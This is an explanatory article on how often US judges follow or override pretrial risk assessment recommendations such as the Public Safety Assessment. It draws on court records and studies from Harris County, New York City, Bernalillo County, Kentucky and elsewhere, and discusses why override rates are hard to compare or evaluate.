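# How often judges follow pretrial risk assessment recommendations, and whether their departures are right

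## How a risk score reaches a judge, and what counts as following it

Pretrial risk assessment estimates, mostly from age and criminal record, how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again if a judge releases them while the case is pending. Courts across the United States have adopted it over the past two decades, largely in the hope of jailing fewer people before trial without a rise in crime or missed hearings. The result is a risk score, a number or label that ranks people by this likelihood. Many courts attach a recommendation to the score: release, release with conditions, cash bail or detention. Judges are free to ignore the recommendation and often do. It is therefore unclear how much the scores change what happens to defendants, and whether a judge who departs from the advice tends to know something that the score leaves out.

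Much of the research concerns one tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The foundation Arnold Ventures funded its development. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) supplies courts with guides and training for the PSA. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the tool's designers worked from about 750,000 past cases, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts were using it, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025).

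### The first hearing

At the first appearance, or bail hearing, shortly after an arrest, a judge or a lesser judicial officer decides whether the person goes free while the case is pending, and on what terms. No court has yet found the person guilty, so detention is supposed to be the exception. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the process in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff in the clerk's office look the person up in online record systems, calculate the PSA scores and print a sheet with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer may mention the person's job, family or years in the area, and the prosecutor may add details about the incident or the person's record.

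The judge then chooses between a signature bond, which releases the person on a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail. Either can carry conditions such as monitoring, drug testing or an order to stay away from someone.

Elsewhere the judge may have much less information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes Kentucky in the early 2010s, where a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, worked out a risk level and phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge then decided in a few minutes. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers four Utah counties where judges decided without a live hearing. They logged into an online system, read the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, looked up criminal history if they wished, and entered a decision.

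The fullest account comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studies a large mid-Atlantic city with a locally built tool. Judges there can release defendants on a promise to return, release them with non-monetary conditions, set monetary bail (usually a 10% deposit) or detain them outright. They generally decide from a written report before the hearing starts. The hearing lasts under five minutes. The defendant appears by video from the jail, the judge typically asks nothing, and the prosecutor is almost never present. The report includes much that the algorithm does not use, including the detailed charges, the defendant's address, race and gender, and notes from a pretrial officer. In about 8% of cases, that officer recommended departing from the algorithm's recommendation, nearly always towards detention.

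Hearings are also short outside that city. *Some Observations Pretrial Hearings Before and After the PFA* reports that bond hearings observed in four Illinois counties lasted four to six minutes. Median lengths stayed between four and seven minutes after the state's Pretrial Fairness Act, although detention hearings grew longer.

A judge's order also doesn't by itself determine whether someone is released. Someone with a signature bond may stay in jail because immigration authorities want them or because they violated the terms of an earlier release, and someone with cash bail may pay it and leave the same day.

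### From nine facts to a recommendation

The PSA uses nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any prior sentence to incarceration. It does not use race or gender. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, four factors are used for a failure-to-appear score and seven for a new-arrest score, each running from 1 (lowest risk) to 6. A third calculation produces a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand and combining the three results into one number.

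The arithmetic is simple enough to follow on paper. The table applies the new-arrest points from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) to an invented 30-year-old defendant.

| Factor | Points | Invented defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 0 |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 |
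| Missed court date in past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 2 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 at most | 8 |

Seven or eight points convert to a score of 5, which puts this person one step below the top of the scale. Even at that score, most released people in the New Mexico felony cases that Severson and colleagues examined had no new arrests or charges while their case was open. The share was 66.0% at a new-arrest score of 5, compared with 92.0% at 1 and 59.6% at 6. Court attendance varied more across the failure-to-appear scale, from 90.0% at a score of 1 to 48.5% at 6.

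Each jurisdiction draws up its own decision-making framework, a table or formula that turns scores into advice for the judge. APPR calls this a release conditions matrix. Suppose the invented defendant also scores 5 for failure to appear. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts that pair of scores in Risk Level V, where the advice is a detention hearing, with maximum supervision if the judge releases the person anyway. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* puts the same pair in Release Level 3, which means release with court-date notifications and a weekly check-in.

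Both tables start from the same estimate of risk, but they differ in how much risk local officials will accept and what they can offer in place of jail. APPR's *Promoting Success* advises that a matrix should never include detention, which is hard to reconcile with the New Orleans table. The mid-Atlantic city's tool recommends detention for everyone with the top new-arrest score, about 16% of cases. A judge who releases one of these people is overriding a policy as much as a prediction. In Boone County, releasing someone of similar risk might count as following the recommendation.

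### Agreement and reliance

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the recommendation. It is written P(D = R), where D is the decision and R is the recommendation, and anyone with the court's records can compute it. An override is any decision that differs from the recommendation. Angelova and colleagues call an override harsh when the judge is stricter than the recommendation and lenient when the judge is less strict.

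It helps to separate overrides of release recommendations from overrides of detention recommendations, because judges can agree with the algorithm in more than 80% of cases and still reject most of its recommendations to detain. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The overall override rate was still only 18%, because so few cases carried a recommendation to detain.

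Reliance is how much seeing the score or recommendation changes a judge's decisions. For a single case, D(1) is the decision the judge would make with the score or recommendation, and D(0) is the decision without it, counting detention as 1 and release as 0. Reliance is D(1) − D(0). Nobody can observe both decisions for the same case, so researchers estimate an average difference by comparing groups of similar cases.

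How often a judge agrees with the tool is weak evidence of how much the judge relies on it. Suppose a judge never reads the score and releases 80 of every 100 defendants for reasons unrelated to it. If the tool also recommends release for 80 of every 100, the two will still agree in about 68 cases out of 100.

| | Tool recommends release | Tool recommends detention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 64 | 16 | 80 |
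| Judge detains | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose a tool recommends release in 80 cases out of 100, and a judge who never sees its recommendations independently releases 80 out of 100. By chance, they would agree on 64 releases and 4 detentions, or 68 cases, though the judge relied on the tool in none. If both released 90 in 100, they would agree in 82. Real judges will agree with a score they haven't seen even more often than chance implies, because they look at the same criminal record used to calculate it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report on the Dane County trial, which randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation. The judge's decision matched it in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had.

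A score can also influence decisions in ways that release rates and agreement rates don't show. If it makes a judge stricter with ten people and more lenient with ten others, the release rate can stay the same even though twenty decisions changed. A judge might also set cash bail because of a high number on the sheet when the framework advised release, so that the score itself caused the override. The judge is also seldom the only person who reads the score. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, note that prosecutors and defence lawyers in Dane County got the sheet whenever the judicial officer did, so any effect measured there includes the effect of what the lawyers did with it.

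Studies also differ in how they code cash bail. In the Dane County and Utah studies, it counts as a departure when the tool recommended release without payment. Angelova and colleagues instead sort people by whether they got out, so a defendant given cash bail counts as released if they pay and as detained if they cannot. They argue that setting a high bail amount is effectively detention, which seems fair for their city, where the tool recommends only release or detention. But under this coding, two people with the same order can be classified differently because one has more money. The choice also affects the override rate. In their data, 83% of defendants got out before trial, and 37% of those had monetary conditions from the first hearing, or roughly 31% of all defendants. Most of these people would count as harsh overrides if the study measured against release without payment. Override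 rates from different courts are therefore not comparable until one has checked how each study codes cash bail.

### What would make an override right

In the New Mexico figures, people with a new-arrest score of 6 have about a 40% chance of a new arrest or charge. Suppose a judge releases one of them and the person is back in jail within the month. That outcome doesn't show that the score was right or the judge wrong, because a 40% chance is compatible with either result.

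A risk score can be checked against the outcomes of a group. It is well calibrated if, among people whom it gives a 10% chance of misconduct, close to 10% go on to commit it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts and algorithms, that very few validation studies report calibration. Judges' overrides can also be checked across a group. Suppose judges release 100 people against a recommendation to detain, all with a score at which 40% usually commit misconduct. If 15 of them do, the judges have picked out safer people whom the score grouped with riskier ones. If 40 do, the judges did no better than choosing at random. If 60 do, whatever the judges relied on led them to choose riskier people. Small differences from 40 don't settle the question, because with 100 people chance alone can easily move the count by up to ten in either direction.

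A judge can improve on even a perfectly calibrated score. The score sorts people into only six levels, and people at the same level differ in ways a judge may be able to see, such as a threat against a witness or a new job. The accuracy of overrides depends on whether judges use such facts well or react to facts that predict nothing.

Judges override some recommendations for reasons unrelated to prediction. Two judges may both accept that a man has a 30% chance of missing court and disagree on whether 30% is high enough to jail him. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency isn't mistaken for poor prediction. Imai and colleagues raise a more basic problem in the Utah paper. A risk score estimates what a person will do if released without bail, not whether bail would change it. If someone would miss court with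 or without cash bail, setting bail won't prevent it, even if their score is high.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Lenient overrides are fairly straightforward to test, because the defendants are released and their conduct is recorded. Harsh overrides are much harder to test, because no one can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people, and the judge releases 88 and detains 12, about the rate in the mid-Atlantic city. If 15 of the 88 miss court or face a new arrest, we still don't know how many of the 12 would have done the same.

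There is no record of whether the 12 people the judge jailed would have offended if released, because jail prevented them from doing so. The share who would have could be anything from 0%, which would mean the judge jailed all 12 needlessly, to 100%, which would mean the judge was right about every one. The misconduct rate for the whole group of 100 could therefore be anything from 15% to 27%. This is called the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes, or labels, a researcher can see.

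The 12 may differ from the 88 despite having the same score, because the judge may have detained them over something in the police report. Assuming that they would have behaved like the 88, which would give about two offenders, ignores the judge's skill in spotting such differences, which is what we are trying to measure. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. When Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes first with the best case and then with the worst, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

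Assessments of lenient overrides can also be biased, because the usual failure rate for a given score comes from people whom judges chose to release, and those left in jail may well have been riskier. A 40% failure rate among released people with a score of 6 could therefore understate the rate for everyone with that score, and make judges look less skilled at choosing whom to release than they were.

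Cash bail adds another problem. When a defendant pays bail and is released, researchers can observe how that person behaves under cash bail, but they need to know how the same person would have behaved without it. The methods for getting around these problems rely on some element of chance, either in which cases come with a score or in which judge hears a case.

### What a new arrest or a missed date measures

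Even the outcomes on record only approximate what judges care about. The PSA's definition of a new arrest includes a citation or summons as well as a trip to jail, and it requires no conviction. Nonviolent offences count the same however serious they are. The police never learn of many crimes, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the gap between recorded and actual crime varies with the resources a place gives to law enforcement. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, people released there will collect more arrests for the same behaviour, and a judge who is quick to detain its residents will look like a better forecaster than they are. A score built on arrest records has the same bias, so comparing the judge with the score will not remove it.

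Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in missed court dates, which do not depend on policing in the same way. But they do depend on how the court responds. The PSA counts a missed hearing as a failure to appear only if the court issues a warrant or takes a similar step, so if a judge lets a first absence pass, it isn't recorded as one. The record also doesn't show whether a person fled or turned up a day late.

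Studies also track people for different lengths of time. Severson and colleagues counted misconduct only while the case was open, about 114 days on average, whereas the Utah study counted new arrests over two years. The failure rates from the two studies can't be compared directly, and when misconduct is counted only while a case is open, people in slower courts have more time to fail. The New Mexico researchers could use only 10,872 of 53,268 cases, partly because jail release logs were missing, had wrong dates, or existed only as handwritten pages and poor scans.

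## Court records of how often judges follow or override

In New York City, judges follow a release recommendation in 83% of misdemeanor cases and 30% of violent felony cases. These two figures come from the same tool, courts and years, yet they span most of the range found in court records anywhere. Courts also differ in whether judges override mainly to be stricter or milder. Some of the variation is real, and some comes from how the people compiling the records define a recommendation and what they count as following it.

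### Where judges were stricter than the advice

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, people jailed on misdemeanor charges because they could not pay bail sued the county. In *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that hearing officers, the magistrates who set bail there, rejected 66.3% of recommendations for a personal bond in 2015. A personal bond lets defendants leave jail without paying, though they owe a set sum if they miss court. Clement (2018) repeated the figure in an appeals court opinion in the same case that upheld most of the ruling.

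The recommendations came from the county's Pretrial Services office, which used a local 17-item tool instead of the PSA. By the time a hearing officer received the office's report, the case already had a bail amount from a schedule based on charge and criminal history. The plaintiffs' expert calculated that hearing officers kept this amount in 88.9% of misdemeanor cases, and the county's expert calculated 80.7%. Hearings typically lasted one or two minutes. When hearing officers overrode a recommendation, they therefore mostly kept another official default, the scheduled bail, which required no new judgement about the defendant.

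Hearing officers denied personal bonds more often when Pretrial Services recommended closer supervision. They denied a personal bond to 56.3% of the 9,388 people recommended for one with standard conditions and 84.8% of the 4,816 recommended for one with enhanced supervision. They also denied a personal bond to 96.9% of the 11,935 people for whom the office made no recommendation.

This last figure makes it harder to conclude that hearing officers ignored the office's recommendations. About 44% of people with a standard recommendation got a personal bond, against 3% of people with none. Some of that gap may exist because hearing officers relied on the recommendations. But the two groups probably differed in other ways, and an unwritten policy at the time required two verified references before anyone could leave on a personal bond. People whose references the staff could not reach may have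 had little chance of getting one, whatever the office recommended.

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool scores people from 0 to 25 on their likelihood of attending court, with 25 the most likely. It then recommends release on recognizance (release on a promise to return, with no conditions), recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options. It recommended release on recognizance for 88% of people. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanor cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases.

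Judges followed advice against release on recognizance much more often than advice for it. They followed advice against it in 75% of misdemeanors, 89% of nonviolent felonies and 96% of violent felonies. When they departed from the advice in felony cases, they were therefore almost always harsher than recommended.

The charge made a large difference even among people with identical scores. Among people who had a perfect score of 25 and were recommended for release on recognizance, judges granted it in 95% of misdemeanor cases, 71% of nonviolent felony cases and 39% of violent felony cases. Within violent felonies, judges followed the recommendation for 48% of people charged with assault and 11% of people charged with firearm or weapons offences.

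Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the score already includes, and note that people charged with violent felonies return to court slightly more often than others. State law partly supports their view, because it requires judges to choose conditions that will secure a return to court and does not let them set bail because someone seems dangerous. But it also requires judges to consider several factors that the tool omits. Since 2022, judges have had to consider in every case any history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged offence caused serious harm.

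The evidence that these judges were mistaken is also weaker than it looks because of the selective labels problem. An earlier validation study found that 96% of people with a score of 25 attended every court date, but that figure covers only people who were released.

Court records are better for finding where judges depart from a tool's recommendations than for assessing whether they were right to do so. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release on recognizance, judges granted it to 43% of white people, 32% of Hispanic people and 26% of Black people, although the tool recommended it at almost the same rate for all three groups. Adjusting for criminal history, housing, charge and other factors reduced the gap between Black and white defendants from 17 percentage points to 9. The data group robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping into a single charge category, so differences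 in the alleged offence could explain some of the remaining gap.

### Where judges were milder

A large county in the southeastern United States shows the opposite pattern. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) studied 8,486 people who entered the county's jail in 2017 and 2018 and received PSA scores. Pretrial services officers recommended detaining 78% of them, and judges detained 39%. The judge agreed with the officer in 53% of cases, was more lenient in 43%, and was stricter in 4%.

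The officers' advice was often far more severe than the scores alone would suggest. Officers recommended detention for 53% of people with the lowest new-arrest score, and judges detained 14%. At the highest score, officers recommended detention for 92%, and judges detained 71%. Judges rejected much of the officers' advice, but they detained people far more often as scores rose.

The county's decision-making framework did not include a recommendation to detain, but officers could add one themselves and enter it in the data system. Bechtel and colleagues compare the judge's decision with the officer's recommendation, rather than the framework's.

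The same data give a very different result if the framework's own advice is the benchmark. Because it always advised some form of release, each of the 5,150 releases agrees with it and each of the 3,336 detentions is a harsh override:

- Against the officers' advice, agreement is 53%, with 4% harsh overrides and 43% lenient ones.
- Against the framework's advice, agreement is 61%, with 39% harsh overrides and no lenient ones.

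These judges are more lenient than their officers advise, but they jail two in five people whom the framework would have released. The officers' advice is the better benchmark for how judges respond to their staff, and the framework's advice is better for measuring how closely decisions follow the PSA policy. Even the 61% figure probably overstates agreement with the framework, because the study did not compare release conditions. A judge who released someone under much heavier supervision than the framework advised would still count as agreeing.

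Bechtel and colleagues also summarise a 2022 study, by Copp, Casey and others, of a large southeastern judicial district that used a tool developed in Virginia. Judges' decisions there matched the tool's recommendation in fewer than half of cases and were often more restrictive.

### When a recommendation allows more than one answer

Records from Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, suggest much closer agreement. *The Public Safety Assessment, Preventive Detention, and Rebuttable Presumptions in Bernalillo County* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and colleagues, 2021) compared PSA recommendations with the conditions judges set in 13,261 felony cases filed between July 2017 and June 2021. Judges matched the recommendation in 78.1% of cases, were stricter in 12.4% and were more lenient in 9.5%.

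Some of that agreement comes from generous matching rules. The county's framework has four levels of supervised release, from little more than court reminders at level 1 to frequent visits and possible drug testing at level 4. The rules count release with any pretrial supervision as following the recommendation at every level, so ordering intensive supervision for a level 1 defendant counts as agreement. Dropping level 1 supervision counts as a lenient override, even though it removes little more than the reminders. Judges dropped supervision in 30.2% of level 1 cases.

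For the riskiest group, the framework recommends detention if the constitutional requirements are met and release with maximum conditions if they are not. Supervised release therefore counts as following the recommendation. This recommendation applied to 23.8% of the 23,345 felony cases with a PSA from which the researchers drew their sample.

New Jersey once gave its judges a similar two-part recommendation. According to an opinion of the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2017), the courts ended the practice in a March 2017 memorandum, explaining that they had never meant the two options to carry equal weight. On that reading, releasing someone in the top category on strict conditions is a lenient override, whereas in Bernalillo County it counts as agreement.

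The Bernalillo sample also leaves out some of the cases where disagreement could be most serious. Ferguson and colleagues excluded 1,873 cases in which prosecutors had moved for detention, because the judge at the first hearing could not set conditions in those cases. The remaining cases came from a sample built to measure missed hearings and new charges, so they include only people who spent some time free before their case closed. The 78.1% figure also does not describe New Mexico as a whole, because frameworks vary between the state's judicial districts, as Severson and colleagues note.

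New Jersey has used the PSA statewide since 2017, but there is less evidence there on how often judges follow its recommendations. The state's framework can recommend release without conditions, release at one of four monitoring levels, or no release. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, found only three cases in 2017 in which judges set cash bail as an initial condition of release. New Jersey judges therefore almost never override a recommendation by setting cash bail, the most common form of harsh override in many other courts.

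A New Jersey recommendation may also depend little on the PSA score. Anderson and colleagues report that charges such as murder, sexual assault and carjacking almost always lead to a "no release" recommendation, whatever the PSA result. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), staff complete the PSA and then check whether any charge carries a legal presumption of detention, as murder does. If a judge detains a person charged with murder, the decision matches the recommendation, but the match doesn't show whether the judge used the PSA.

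The New Jersey Courts report for 2022 to 2024 tests how well PSA scores predict misconduct but has no section on how often judges follow the recommendations. The closest substitute is a courtroom observation study, *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (Rengifo et al., 2021), which used a random sample of 372 supervised release hearings in two New Jersey courts. Prosecutors asked for something other than the recommended monitoring in 16% of the hearings, and judges granted most of these requests, which increased supervision. Judges therefore imposed stricter supervision than recommended at a prosecutor's request in between 8% and 16% of hearings. The study does not report how often judges departed from the recommendations on their own initiative.

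In 39% of the hearings, observers also noted at least one sign of a shortened review. They checked, for example, whether the judge told the defendant the risk scores and monitoring conditions. Some judges who followed the recommendation may therefore have approved the default without much thought.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table lists the figures from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Bechtel and colleagues, Ferguson and colleagues, and Goh and colleagues. Three of the four places appear twice under different definitions. The Harris County percentages are approximate because the county counted recommendations by person and outcomes by case.

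| Place and period | Tool | Number | What counts as following | Agreement | Harsh | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris County, misdemeanors, 2015 | Local, 17 items | 14,204 | Granting a recommended personal bond | 34% | 66% | None possible |
| Harris County, with "detain" advice added | Local, 17 items | 18,920 | As above, or denying a personal bond when staff advised "detain" | About 50% | About 50% | Under 1% |
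| Southeastern county, 2017–2018 | PSA | 8,486 | Releasing or detaining as the officer advised | 53% | 4% | 43% |
| Southeastern county, framework only | PSA | 8,486 | Releasing | 61% | 39% | None possible |
| Bernalillo County, felonies, 2017–2021 | PSA | 13,261 | Setting conditions in the recommended category, with supervision levels merged | 78.1% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| New York City, violent felonies recommended for release on recognizance, 2021–2023 | Local, court attendance | 34,726 | Release on recognizance | 30% | 70% | None possible |
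| New York City, counting supervised release too | Local, court attendance | 34,726 | Release on recognizance or supervised release | 59% | 41% | None possible |

Harris County's two-thirds override rate covers only recommendations to release. Pretrial Services also advised "detain" for 4,716 people, and hearing officers denied a personal bond to 97.1% of them. Including these cases lowers the override rate to about half. Texas law barred outright pretrial detention in most misdemeanor cases, so "detain" meant setting a high bail, and anyone who could pay it went free. Conversely, 798 people who were granted a personal bond in 2015 stayed in jail until their case ended or they posted a secured bail.

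Staff in Harris County had also changed some of the tool's results before a hearing officer saw them. The tool added a point for not owning a car and another for having no landline phone. The director of Pretrial Services testified that when these signs of poverty had raised a score, his staff normally recommended a personal bond anyway. A hearing officer who refused that bond was rejecting the staff's recommendation but acting in line with the score.

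In New York, the definition of release changes the agreement rate most. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release on recognizance, judges released 30% on recognizance, put 29% on supervised release, and set bail or ordered detention for 41%. Counting supervised release as agreement raises the rate from 30% to 59%. This broader definition suits a study of who faces bail or jail, but a study of whether judges impose more conditions than the tool advises is better served by counting only release on recognizance.

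The override rate also depends on the mix of release and detention recommendations. In the southeastern county, judges released 55% of people whom officers wanted detained and detained 19% of people whom officers wanted released. The figures in the mid-Atlantic city described earlier were 54% and 12%, although that study classified people by whether they were actually released. Judges in the two places responded roughly similarly to each kind of recommendation, but the override rate was 47% in the county and 18% in the city.

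Most of the difference arises because the county's officers recommended detention for 78% of people and the city's tool did so for about 16%. If the county's judges had kept their override rate for each kind of advice but only 16% of people had carried a recommendation to detain, their overall rate would have been about 25%:

0.16 × 55% + 0.84 × 19% ≈ 25%

The judges would probably have responded differently to advice that singled out fewer and riskier people. The calculation shows only how much severe recommendations can raise an override rate.

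A lenient court will follow lenient recommendations more often and strict ones less often. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed 72% of recommendations for release on recognizance, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But they followed only 67% of recommendations against it, compared with 91% to 97% in the other boroughs. Bronx judges released more people on recognizance whatever the recommendation, so their high agreement with recommendations for release is poor evidence that they trusted the tool more.

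The law can also cause judges' decisions to match the recommendations. New York judges may set bail in virtually all violent felony cases, but the state's bail reform law restricts it more for other charges. That may explain some of the 83% agreement in misdemeanor cases, where judges often had less freedom to set bail.

### Whether the score mattered and who was right

None of these records show whether a judge looked at the recommendation. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this about New York, and add that low agreement does not necessarily mean that judges read the advice and rejected it. In the southeastern county, officers recommended release for 22% of people and judges released 61%. Officers and judges agreed in 53% of cases, and would have agreed in 44% by chance.

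Some of the studies also compare what happened after judges followed or overrode the recommendations. In Bernalillo County, Ferguson and colleagues found that defendants faced new charges in 14.8% of cases where judges were more lenient than the recommendation, 17.5% where they followed it and 21.4% where they were stricter. Defendants missed hearings in 17.8%, 20.6% and 23.7% of those cases, respectively. Both rates were lowest where judges were more lenient, although Ferguson and colleagues write that following the recommendation gave the best results.

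The comparison also doesn't show that milder decisions were better. Lenient overrides were especially common at supervision level 1, where the PSA had already rated people as fairly low risk. Judges may also have noticed signs of trouble in the cases where they imposed extra conditions. Either explanation would produce the same ordering even if the conditions had no effect. A fairer test would compare people with the same scores.

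Bechtel and colleagues compared new arrests among people who had been released and whose cases had closed. Among those released against an officer's advice to detain, 17.1% had a new arrest, compared with 7.1% of those the officer had recommended releasing. After they adjusted for PSA scores, age, sex and race, the odds of a new arrest were still about a third higher in the first group, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. The officers' advice to detain may have added little information about new arrests to what the scores and demographics provided.

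That result is based on 1,575 of the 5,150 people released, because about half of all the cases in the study were still open. Cases that close quickly may differ from those that take longer. The comparison also excludes the 352 cases in which judges detained someone the officer had recommended releasing.

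## Kentucky before and after its 2011 bail law

Court records can show whether a judge's decision matched a recommendation, but not what the judge would have done without one. Comparing decisions before and after a rule change offers a way to find out. Kentucky's House Bill 463 (HB 463), which took effect in June 2011, required judges throughout the state to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without payment the default for most defendants. Judges soon set cash bail less often. But the number of people leaving jail rose much less than the new default implied, and more than half of the change in bail decisions had faded by early 2016.

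*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* (Molyneaux, 2024) reports that Kentucky had used some kind of pretrial risk assessment since 1976. The state's jail and prison population grew by 45% between 2000 and 2010, more than three times the national average (Albright, 2019, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*). For budget reasons, legislators wanted to make more use of risk assessment and keep fewer people in jail before trial.

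### What the law asked of judges

The score came from the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a 12-item checklist that the state's pretrial agency had built. A pending case added seven points and a past conviction for escape added three. The other ten items added one or two points each and included having no verified address, having no verified means of support, and having a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 to 24 as high.

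A hypothetical defendant who is arrested while another case is pending (7 points), has no verified address (2) and has a prior misdemeanor conviction (2) would score 11, or moderate risk. A history of drug abuse (2) and a missed court date in an earlier misdemeanor case (2) would raise the score to 15, or high risk. The pretrial officer who phoned the judge gave only the risk level, so the judge heard the same level for a defendant with 6 points as for one with 13.

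HB 463 didn't change how risk was calculated, but it changed what judges had to do with the result. Officers could previously leave the risk level out of the phone call, but now they had to include it. The law also made non-financial release (release without a secured bond) the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could still set cash bail but had to give a reason. According to Albright, a few words to the pretrial officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

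The default was a large change from existing practice. In the Kentucky cases that Albright analysed in 2025, about 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had granted non-financial release in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the default would have had to cover scores below 4 instead of scores below 14. The legislature had made a policy choice about how many defendants should be released without paying, and used the risk score only to select them.

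These judges had access to risk scores before June 2011, but sources differ on how much they used them. Molyneaux writes that many judges chose not to use the tool while it was optional, whereas Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. If Albright is right, the changes after June 2011 mostly reflect the new default rather than judges seeing a score for the first time. Albright's later study tries to isolate the effect of that default.

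### Less cash bail, but few extra releases

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) compares bail decisions, releases and misconduct before and after the law took effect, using records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. In the law's first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points (The Intercept, 2020). The rise was larger among people whom the tool rated low or moderate risk, as one would expect if the default caused it.

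The share of people released before trial rose much less, from 63% to 67%. The two results are compatible because many people who receive cash bail pay it. Suppose judges stop requiring money from 13 more defendants in every 100, and only four more leave jail. If nothing else changed, the other nine would have paid and gone home anyway. The law still spared those nine the expense, and perhaps some hours or days in jail while they raised the money. But a study of bail orders alone would have greatly overstated how much the law reduced detention.

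The change in bail orders also faded, and by the start of 2016 more than half of the initial rise in non-financial release had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Researchers have since seen early effects fade elsewhere.

The overall release rate fell even further, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform, according to Stevenson and Doleac's (2018) report for the American Constitution Society. Yet judges were apparently granting non-financial release somewhat more often than before the law. This could happen if the people who still received cash bail had more trouble paying it, perhaps because judges set higher amounts. The mix of people whom police brought to jail may also have changed.

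Stevenson found that missed court dates and new arrests rose along with releases, although supporters of risk assessment had hoped that better information would let judges free more people without increasing misconduct. Even jailing people at random prevents some misconduct, so the rise doesn't show that judges had been detaining the riskiest people. The nine in 100 who would have paid bail anyway may also have missed more court dates because they no longer stood to lose a deposit.

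### The switch to the PSA in 2013

Kentucky replaced its own checklist with the PSA on July 1, 2013. Unlike the PSA, the old tool combined the risks of missing court and of a new arrest in a single score. It also relied partly on interviews to collect items such as address and means of support, which the PSA leaves out.

There is little sign that switching to the PSA made judges follow the recommendations more often for long. The PSA was built from a much larger set of cases than the old checklist, so the switch might have persuaded judges who had ignored the recommendations because they thought the checklist was crude. But by the beginning of 2016, when the PSA had been in use for two and a half years, more than half of the early gain in non-financial release was gone. Any increase due to the PSA was too small or too brief to restore that gain.

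That comparison cannot show what would have happened if Kentucky had kept the old checklist. The decline might have been steeper. The switch also makes it harder to follow the same kind of defendant over time, because someone the old checklist rated moderate might fall into a different group under the PSA. Albright ended her 2019 analysis on June 30, 2013, the day before the switch.

### How often judges overrode the default

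Under HB 463, a judge who set cash bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant was overriding the default. Stevenson and Doleac found that the median Kentucky judge granted non-financial release to only 37% of these defendants, and so overrode the default in about two-thirds of cases. Hearing officers in Harris County rejected recommendations for a personal bond at a similar rate.

Judges varied widely around that median. Some granted non-financial release to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others almost never did, although all of them worked under the same statute and received risk levels from the same tool. Some of the variation may reflect differences in their defendants, because the moderate-risk group was broad and crime differs from county to county. Even so, a range this wide suggests that judges applied the default very differently.

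Molyneaux writes that judges departed from the tool two-thirds of the time for all defendants, but that figure is a median across judges, so a judge with 50 cases counts as much as a judge with 5,000. The share of defendants who met an override would be below two-thirds if busy judges were more lenient than others, and above it if they were harsher.

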